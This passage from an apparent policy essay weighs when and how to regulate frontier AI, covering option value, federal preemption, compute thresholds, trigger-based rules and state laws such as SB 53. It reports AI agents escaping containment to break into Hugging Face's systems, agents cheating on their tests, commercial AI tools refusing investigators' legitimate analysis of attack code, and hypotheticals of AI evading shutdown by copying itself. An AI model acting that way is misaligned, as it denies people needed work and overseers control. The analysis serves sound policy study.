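Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before anyone builds a superintelligence from those after. They think the later ones are nearly useless, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. The earlier ones are more promising, but they would work only if developers recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it held back. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both conditions would be met, because new models often have abilities their developers did not predict, and no leading company joined the pause that the 2023 open letter called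 for.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. In 2026 OpenAI's agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems for three days, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, though they were not trying to exterminate anyone. But the breach prompted a response even though it killed nobody. AI Central describes a single week in which OpenAI dropped its opposition to four California bills, the governor signed two of them, and US senators were drafting a new duty of care for AI developers. It also complains that AI companies largely wrote this response and that none of it deals with the poor containment that let the agents out.

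Companies have also shown that they can pause for a while. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI paused for 11 days in the autumn, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January. But each company acted alone and only for weeks, which is much easier than getting every competitor to stop.

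The point about power stations and factories is a good reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone soon. It is a weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of control, because people can also come to depend on AI. A government that could no longer run its hospitals or its army without AI would find it very hard to switch it off.

A checkpoint also helps only if somebody there has both the authority and a reason to stop. Richards and his co-authors point out that people have to build data centres. But people have built them quickly, because each one is profitable. Suppose 20 successive steps each add half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and each brings benefits that seem worth it at the time. Nobody stops at any checkpoint, and the total added risk is 10 percentage points.

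### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have restricted cars with almost no disruption, but nobody could have predicted smog or suburban sprawl. By 1960 the harm was obvious, but millions of people lived in places they could leave only by car.

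*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), finds a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they act too late.

Because governments will often be wrong, Collingridge wanted them to favour decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, which does not always mean acting early. Legislators then have to ask which choices would be hard to undo, and how much it is worth giving up to avoid making them too soon.

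### What an open choice is worth

Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it for wild land, which a developer can build on later but cannot easily restore afterwards.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Publishing the weights benefits society by 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing causes a loss of 200, so the expected loss is 20. If the company waits one period, it finds out whether the model is dangerous and publishes only if it is safe.

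| Choice | Benefit of 10 per period | Benefit of 20 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 − 20 = 0 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 10 − 20 = −10 | 20 − 20 = 0 |

With a benefit of 10, waiting is better by 9. With a benefit of 20, the company should publish at once, even though it risks the same disaster, because the benefit lost during a period without the model is greater than the value of the information. The two choices are equally good when the benefit is about 18.

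The last row shows that delay has no value of its own. A company that learns nothing by waiting loses a period of benefits and still faces the same gamble.

Learning a little may not be enough to make waiting worthwhile either. Suppose the company spends the first period on a test that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all dangerous models. With a benefit of 10, waiting and then publishing any model that passes is worth 9 − 9.5, or −0.5, so the company would do slightly better never to publish. Waiting for the test is worthwhile only if it catches more than about 53 per cent of dangerous models.

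Those who want to wait therefore need to explain where the new information will come from. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, is partly an attempt to produce it. According to Ziosi, the law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the supporting evidence, so that officials can check it and write better rules later. In the law's first big test, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) warns that future ones may not be. A government that puts off restrictions until it knows more has more reason to pass an effective reporting law now.

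### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is close to the irreversible choice in the example, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Anthropic chose to wait with its Mythos model, holding it back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months.

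Openly releasing AI models can have large benefits, including for safety. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, the company then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and help contain the breach. Richards and his co-authors add that limits on open release could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

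Holding a model back also achieves less when a similar one is about to appear elsewhere. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months, a company that keeps its weights private only delays open access to that capability by three months. That may be long enough to repair known software flaws, but not to find out how AI will change society. Option value is therefore greatest for the first open model to reach a new level of ability. An American ban would not have stopped Z.ai, so a law on open weights would need support from other countries to preserve much of this value.

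The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both allow anyone to publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. That is right about laws that work by controlling models, though governments can reduce some of those risks by strengthening defences instead. The remaining risk depends on how capable the models become, which is what people hoped to learn by waiting.

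### Federal preemption of state laws

Preemption is a national law's power to override state laws on the same subject. It can close off later choices, because a state that has lost the power to regulate AI cannot use what it learns. The American dispute has moved quickly:

- **July 2025.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025.** President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
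- **March 2026.** A White House framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **June 2026.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
- **July 2026.** The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting.
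- **November 2026.** After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

None of the attempts to override state laws had passed Congress by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

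Federal pressure can work against state AI bills without a federal statute. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier models. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

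A federal law that sets a ceiling on state rules makes it harder to keep options open, because states can't respond to a new danger and nobody can learn from their experiments. A federal floor avoids both problems. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that one panelist, Fiefia, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and objected even to a temporary freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

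The case for a ceiling is that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the panel the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. The association's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the economist expects if preemption speeds up AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate comes from an interested party and relies on its own assumptions. Still, a floor would leave most of the variation that companies complain about.

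A ceiling on state regulation closes off fewer options if it expires. Congress can always repeal a law, but the referendum evidence suggests that it often won't get round to it. With an expiry date, the states recover their powers unless Congress votes again. Accounts differ on whether the FRONTIER Act's preemption expires. thezvi read it as permanent, whereas Keith reported that Fiefia had criticised a three-year provision in the bill. That provision may have been in the June draft instead.

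The bill would leave states free to protect children and enforce general laws, so they would mainly lose powers over frontier models. Existential risk is therefore relevant to this vote. A legislator who thinks catastrophe extremely unlikely can accept the loss of those powers for the sake of uniform rules, but one who takes the risk seriously has reason to insist on minimum standards or an early expiry date.

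### Lock-in through AI itself

People can eventually repeal a bad law because the institutions that defend it change. Leaders die, officials lose interest and younger people have different values. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these causes of change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that an institution could use AI to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. It could store a detailed account of its goals on computers in many places and use error-correcting codes to repair any damage, so the account need never decay. Written goals are ambiguous when circumstances change, but the institution could consult AI systems able to interpret them as its founders intended. If it suspected that those systems had drifted, it could compare them with stored copies of the originals. AI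 systems could also do the institution's work, so it would not need to recruit people who might come to disagree with it. No rival could overthrow it if it had overwhelming economic and military power, or if nearly all the major powers had agreed to establish it.

They argued that this is possible, not that it is likely or desirable. A permanent ban on slavery would also be a case of lock-in. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill went further and argued that there is a serious chance that events within the lifetimes of people now alive will have effects that never fade. He considered institutions run by AI, leaders who no longer age, people's growing power to choose the values of the beings they create, and the first settlement of space.

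If they are right, the later chances to decide come to an end. In the two-period example, the second period might never happen.

One objection is that lock-in requires an institution with no serious rival. In 2026, several companies in two countries are within months of one another in AI development, and none commands an army. That could change if one developer automated its research and pulled far ahead, but for now this is a good reason to think lock-in is not close.

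The argument also assumes that people can give AI systems goals and rely on the systems to keep them. Developers can't currently do this reliably, as the agents that cheated on their tests showed. A would-be dictator who used such systems to run the state might lose control of it to them. This unreliability makes a lasting human dictatorship less likely, but it also raises the risk that humans permanently lose control.

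It is also unclear what legislators should do about lock-in. A central authority with the power to stop dangerous AI projects would help prevent loss of control, but somebody might try to make that authority permanent. The most useful measures are probably those that prevent any company or agency from secretly controlling AI far more advanced than everyone else's, such as outside audits and rules requiring companies to disclose what they use their unreleased models for. People worried about ordinary abuse of power would want many of these measures anyway, so the risk of lock-in mainly adds a reason to pass them before anyone gains such an advantage.

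### Rules that go out of date

The other half of Collingridge's dilemma is that early rules rely on early knowledge. Compute thresholds are the clearest example in AI law. The European Union and California chose different thresholds and define computation in slightly different ways:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
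| What counts | All computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
| Effect | Officials presume that the model poses systemic risk, though its provider can contest this | The model counts as a frontier model |
| Who can update it | The European Commission, which can also designate models below the threshold | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 |

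On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figure in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. These models, some of them among the most capable in the world, therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

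The different ways of counting computation don't fix the problem with the California threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so it covers the main things that SB 53 counts. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceed 10²⁶. The EU's threshold has probably held up better because it is ten times lower, and it may cover more models because it also counts the computation used to produce synthetic training data. But "far fewer" than 10²⁶ could mean that some capable models are close to the EU's threshold too.

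Developers now get more capability from each computing operation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor, although the earlier trend would have implied about 10²⁷ operations. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold that was right when legislators chose it would then be about nine times too high.

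Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower figure to cover more Claude models. Fiefia's bill in Utah and the FRONTIER Act both copied 10²⁶, so an outdated threshold could still be adopted nationwide.

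This is good evidence that early rules date quickly, but weaker evidence for waiting. A legislature that had waited until 2026 and then chosen a better threshold would face the same problem by 2028. A legislature could instead let a regulator change the threshold, as the EU did. An outdated threshold does less harm than an outdated ban, because the models it misses are left unregulated. The danger is that legislators think they have dealt with the problem.

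The same trend limits how long a pause enforced by controlling computing could last. The backslashN discussion considers a plan to publish new training methods while governments monitor all large computing clusters. The plan stops working if clusters too small to monitor become enough for dangerous models. How soon that happens depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need, which nobody knows.

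### Rules that wait for a trigger

A conditional rule is meant to address both sides of the dilemma. Legislators pass it now, but it takes effect only when AI acquires a stated ability. Companies already make similar voluntary commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance abilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping a person with basic technical training to build a biological weapon. They then test for those abilities and use the results when deciding whether to continue developing a model or to release it.

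Rules that take effect only if AI reaches a set trigger suit people who disagree about forecasts. Suppose the restrictions would cost £30 billion a year once in force. A sceptic who sees a 5 per cent chance of AI reaching the trigger expects the rule to cost £1.5 billion a year. Someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent expects it to cost £18 billion a year, but thinks the restrictions will be badly needed if the trigger is reached. Both can vote for the rule, and they would be choosing the restrictions before any company had a dangerous and profitable model to defend.

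Conditional rules fail if people detect the trigger too late. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for the pretraining loss of its models since 2022. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Outsiders learned of this change, which came in February, nine months later and only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures.

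Something similar may have happened at Anthropic, whose safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR investigated how much the company's models were speeding up its work. It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions.

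Legislators can allow for delay by setting the trigger below the level they consider dangerous. If it takes three months to measure an ability and four more to bring a rule into force, AI will have seven months to improve. If the ability doubles every six months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(7/6), or about 2.2, so the trigger must be less than half the dangerous level. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every three months, the factor is 2^(7/3), or about 5, and a safety margin that was generous when the law passed could be far too small. But a lower trigger is also more likely to impose unnecessary restrictions.

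People may also dispute whether AI has reached the trigger. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. If a law took effect at 24 hours, a company could cite the 12-hour estimate in court to argue that the law did not yet apply, while a regulator could cite the upper end of the interval to argue that it might.

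Choosing a more precise measure doesn't necessarily help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss is easy to calculate, but it doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its later model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of general ability (137 against 149). IT之家 reported Kaplan's conclusion that a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warned that developers would find ways to improve the number without becoming any safer, and preferred to combine several measures with outside auditors.

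A company has a conflict of interest when it judges whether its own trigger for action has been met. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when it originally planned to start training its next model, and that Anthropic will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to begin. Amodei's legislative proposals would move some of these judgments to government agencies or licensed testers, who could block a release.

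Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. The wait would start when a company finishes training the model. That date is much easier to establish than how dangerous the model is, so this rule is easier to enforce than one about abilities. It also gives testers some time even if nobody suspects a problem. But the wait is useful only if tests can find the danger in that time, and an assessor would still have to check that the company wasn't already using the model to build its successor.

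Where a rule does depend on a measured ability, legislators have to decide what happens when the result is unclear. If the law in the 24-hour example applies only once a regulator proves that a model has passed the limit, it does not cover Claude Opus 4.6. If the company must instead prove that its model is below the limit, the same result means that the law does cover it. The first version risks missing a dangerous model and the second risks restricting a harmless one, so the choice depends on how likely and how bad a legislator thinks the catastrophe would be.

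## What the AI laws and bills of 2024 to 2026 show

Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have placed legal duties on companies that build frontier models, and California's governor has vetoed a stricter bill. If the same-policies argument is right, these laws should make sense even to someone who thinks AI could never cause extinction. The distraction hypothesis predicts that laws against everyday harms would have lost ground as these laws advanced.

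### Whom the laws cover and what they require

The state laws are meant to prevent disasters far smaller than extinction. Under California's SB 53, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

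- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same figure of 50 people.

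The EU AI Act covers a broader range of harms. Its definition of "systemic risk" includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so widespread discrimination by a general-purpose model could count.

| Law | Whom it covers | Harm that triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and some who modify them | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or a poorly supervised AI | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire yearly auditors, release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk |
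| SB 53, California (in force 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | As SB 53, if the model is developed or used in New York | As SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state |
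| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, among other harms | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from attack |

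Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits may matter outside Illinois, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are. That would give the three states considerable influence over national policy.

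### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Fear of extinction was part of the case for SB 1047. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The employees warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without accounting for whether the model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

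Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047. The main difference is that SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, require a way to shut models down or make companies hire auditors. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states had also moved toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

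The penalties also shrank. Under SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a first violation that hurt someone or damaged property could have cost a developer up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum would have been $100 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

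A less noticed change is that SB 53 covers fewer near misses than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have made developers report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A model acting on its own without a user's request could qualify, and so could a critical failure of the controls around it. Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

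This helps explain why California did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047 might have required one, although OpenAI could have argued that the risk of mass casualties had not risen. The difference matters most to people who take the risk of extinction seriously, because near misses are the only evidence regulators can get about that risk.

### Whether the duties make sense without extinction

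The next table lists the main duties in these texts and whether a legislator who was certain that AI could not cause extinction would still have reason to support each one.

| Duty | Where it appears | If extinction were impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety plan and follow it | SB 1047 and the three state laws | Still useful against weapons and cyberattacks |
| Report serious incidents | All five | Still useful, as in aviation |
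| Protect whistleblowers | SB 1047, SB 53, SB 315 | Still useful, because staff often learn of dangers first |
| Undergo independent audits | SB 1047, SB 315 | Still useful, though a cheaper audit might do |
| Protect models from theft and attack | SB 1047, EU AI Act | Still useful, because criminals could misuse a stolen model |
| Release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties | SB 1047 | Still useful, as with any dangerous product |
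| Be able to shut a model down | SB 1047 | Useful for a faulty model, but much more important if models might resist |
| Assess the risks of models used inside the company | SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 | Partly useful, because such models can attack outsiders |
| Check customers who rent enough computing to train a frontier model | SB 1047 | Of doubtful value, since its main purpose is nonproliferation |

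Most of the duties can be justified without appealing to existential risk, including the ban on dangerous releases that helped make SB 1047 so controversial. Governments already stop companies from selling drugs and aircraft that could kill many people, without believing that either could end humanity.

Of the duties that became law, the duty to assess internal use is the closest to the extreme risk. California, New York and Illinois all make large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use themselves, and the California and New York laws mention models that get around oversight. The attack on Hugging Face provided a reason for this duty that doesn't depend on concern about loss of control, since agents that OpenAI was still testing harmed another company. Before 2026, someone who dismissed loss of control might have seen little point in the duty, because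 the public can't ask an unreleased model for advice about poisons.

The case for these laws depends little on extinction risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a disclosure law costs companies a total of $20 million a year and reduces the risk of some disaster by a tenth. If the disaster only just meets the $1 billion trigger, the law breaks even if such disasters would otherwise happen once every five years. For a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage, it breaks even at a yearly probability of 1 in 100. A legislator could accept the second figure without considering extinction. The costs are invented, but they would have to be far higher before the case for publishing a safety framework depended on existential risk.

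People who dislike talk of extinction have reached the same conclusion. A writer at Talking Points Memo called predictions of extinction "a big distraction" from lesser disasters, but he still wanted government oversight. He compared the present situation to offering private companies a trillion-dollar prize for building the first nuclear weapon, without safety rules or government inspection. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute compared the three state laws and judged compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

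This is good evidence for the same-policies argument, but the table concerns only whether a duty is justified, not why it became law. Many of the people who pressed for these laws were worried about losing control of AI, and without those people legislators might not have thought of regulating frontier models separately. A sceptic can therefore support SB 53 even though it exists partly because of a fear that the sceptic rejects.

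### Whether laws against disasters pushed out other laws

In October 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published a complaint that made two claims, that industry backs the bills lawmakers pass against disasters and that lawmakers neglect everyday harms.

Industry support has varied from bill to bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic later supported the milder SB 53.

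The critics' best example is SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the bill's formal title, a frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A company that published those two documents would have been protected from lawsuits over carelessness that killed many people. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* reported that OpenAI publicly supported the bill. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits.

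The claim of neglect is harder to defend. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research group LawAI, reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decisions as well as rogue AI. California alone passed 24 AI laws in 2024 and 2025, according to FREOPP's *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*. SB 53 was one of them, and others set rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* noted that twenty states had passed laws on deepfakes in election campaigns by 2025.

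Some legislators have pursued both aims together. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* describes SB 315 as part of a wider package of AI protections. Another proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would make frontier developers and large chatbot providers publish a single plan for public safety and child protection.

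Congress's record is nearly the reverse of the complaint. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, as Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts. It has passed no comparable law on frontier models. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* reported that the Senate unanimously approved a bill in January 2026 that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes. Reason thought the pending Senate bill most likely to become law was a ban on AI companions for children.

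Counting laws can mislead, because a weak law counts as much as a strong one. Some subjects are also easier to legislate on than others. Few legislators want to defend sexual deepfakes or chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, and rules against them affect a limited number of products. A law against discrimination in lending, hiring and insurance affects companies throughout the economy. Legislators could pass dozens of popular AI laws and still neglect the everyday harms that are expensive to fix.

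### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado is the best test of that possibility. Its AI Act was the first comprehensive state law on AI, and applied to systems that help make important decisions about consumers and employees. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (March 2026), MacCleery wrote that the state had "stripped" the law "down to the studs". The changes removed a duty of care (a requirement that companies take reasonable precautions), a ban on algorithmic discrimination, and a requirement to assess a system's effects. MacCleery reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists "apparently" worked to weaken the law, wording that suggests the count is uncertain. She has campaigned for consumer safeguards for 25 years, so her account is partisan.

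This supports the claim that lawmakers have neglected an important everyday harm, but not that laws against disasters caused the neglect. Those laws displaced Colorado's stronger version only if its legislators would have kept it had nobody worried about catastrophe. That could be the case if, for example, they traded one law for the other or ran out of committee time after working on frontier models.

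The timing of state laws counts against the view that frontier laws displace laws on everyday harms. Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier law when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026, after California and New York. Colorado was not among the three, so it had weakened its discrimination law without passing a comprehensive frontier law in its place. The states that did pass one were also passing laws on everyday harms.

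Lobbying is a simpler explanation, and it fits both kinds of law. California's bill on disasters lost its duty to take reasonable care, its audits and its largest penalties before it became SB 53. Colorado's law on discrimination lost its duty of care and its impact assessments. Companies got the most demanding duties removed from both. If fear of catastrophe had been drawing political support away from laws on everyday harms, the disaster laws should have become stronger while the others weakened.

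Displacement could still happen in a subtler way, if supporting a mild law on catastrophe makes it easier for a company to look responsible while it opposes a strict one on discrimination. To check this, we would need to know which companies lobbied on which bills and whether their support for SB 53 won them concessions elsewhere. MacCleery blames decades of corporate influence over politics and doesn't mention any such bargain.

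In at least one case, concern for present harms helped the opponents of a bill on AI disasters. During the fight over SB 1047, members of Congress objected in a letter that the bill ignored demonstrable harms. The Nation (2024) carried the reply that California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them about those same harms. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other bills, and called their argument "bad-faith whataboutism". In The New Republic's view, the letter worked. Newsom's veto message gives other reasons, although his complaint that the bill ignored high-risk uses is similar to the letter's objection. He also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days, which makes it unlikely that SB 1047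 had crowded out work on present harms.

Military AI is another subject where neglect and displacement are easy to confuse. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that talk of runaway AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its masters. Its main example is Lavender, a tool the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt the federal government's lawful activities, but that exemption would probably exist even if nobody had worried about extinction, because American states have little power to regulate the federal government, let alone a foreign army.

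### Proposals to slow AI development

The proposals of late 2026 are much harder to justify without appealing to extreme risk. On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology has little reason to want a way to slow it down, since slower progress would mainly delay cures and cheaper goods by years.

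Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The New Indian Express published a critical summary by Aditya Sinha. Amodei warned that a slightly more capable swarm of badly aligned agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators with the same access as employees should work inside every frontier laboratory;
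- laboratories in democratic countries should agree limits on the rate of progress, with an exemption from competition law;
- the United States should seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and going as far as a full pause.

Some of the steps depend more than others on the extreme risk. Resident evaluators would be useful for finding ordinary security flaws, and people can oppose biological weapons without believing in superintelligence. Competition law would normally prevent competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, so such an agreement needs an unusually strong reason. A full pause needs an even stronger one, because it would give up nearly all the benefits of further progress while it lasted.

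In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called on Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor. It also called for government power to block risky training. Suppose a company produces a new generation every 240 days and would otherwise put each model to work on its successor at once. A 75-day wait would make each generation take up to 315 days, or about 31 per cent longer.

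A legislator worried only about criminals misusing a model could get the same protection, with less burden on companies, by requiring tests before release. One worried about agents attacking other companies could require better containment. The wait on internal use adds protection only if the danger comes from AI improving AI faster than people can check the results. Similarly, SB 1047 would have stopped companies from releasing a dangerous model, while Amodei's proposal would let the government stop them from making one. The power to stop development matters most when a model could do irreparable damage before anyone decided to release it.

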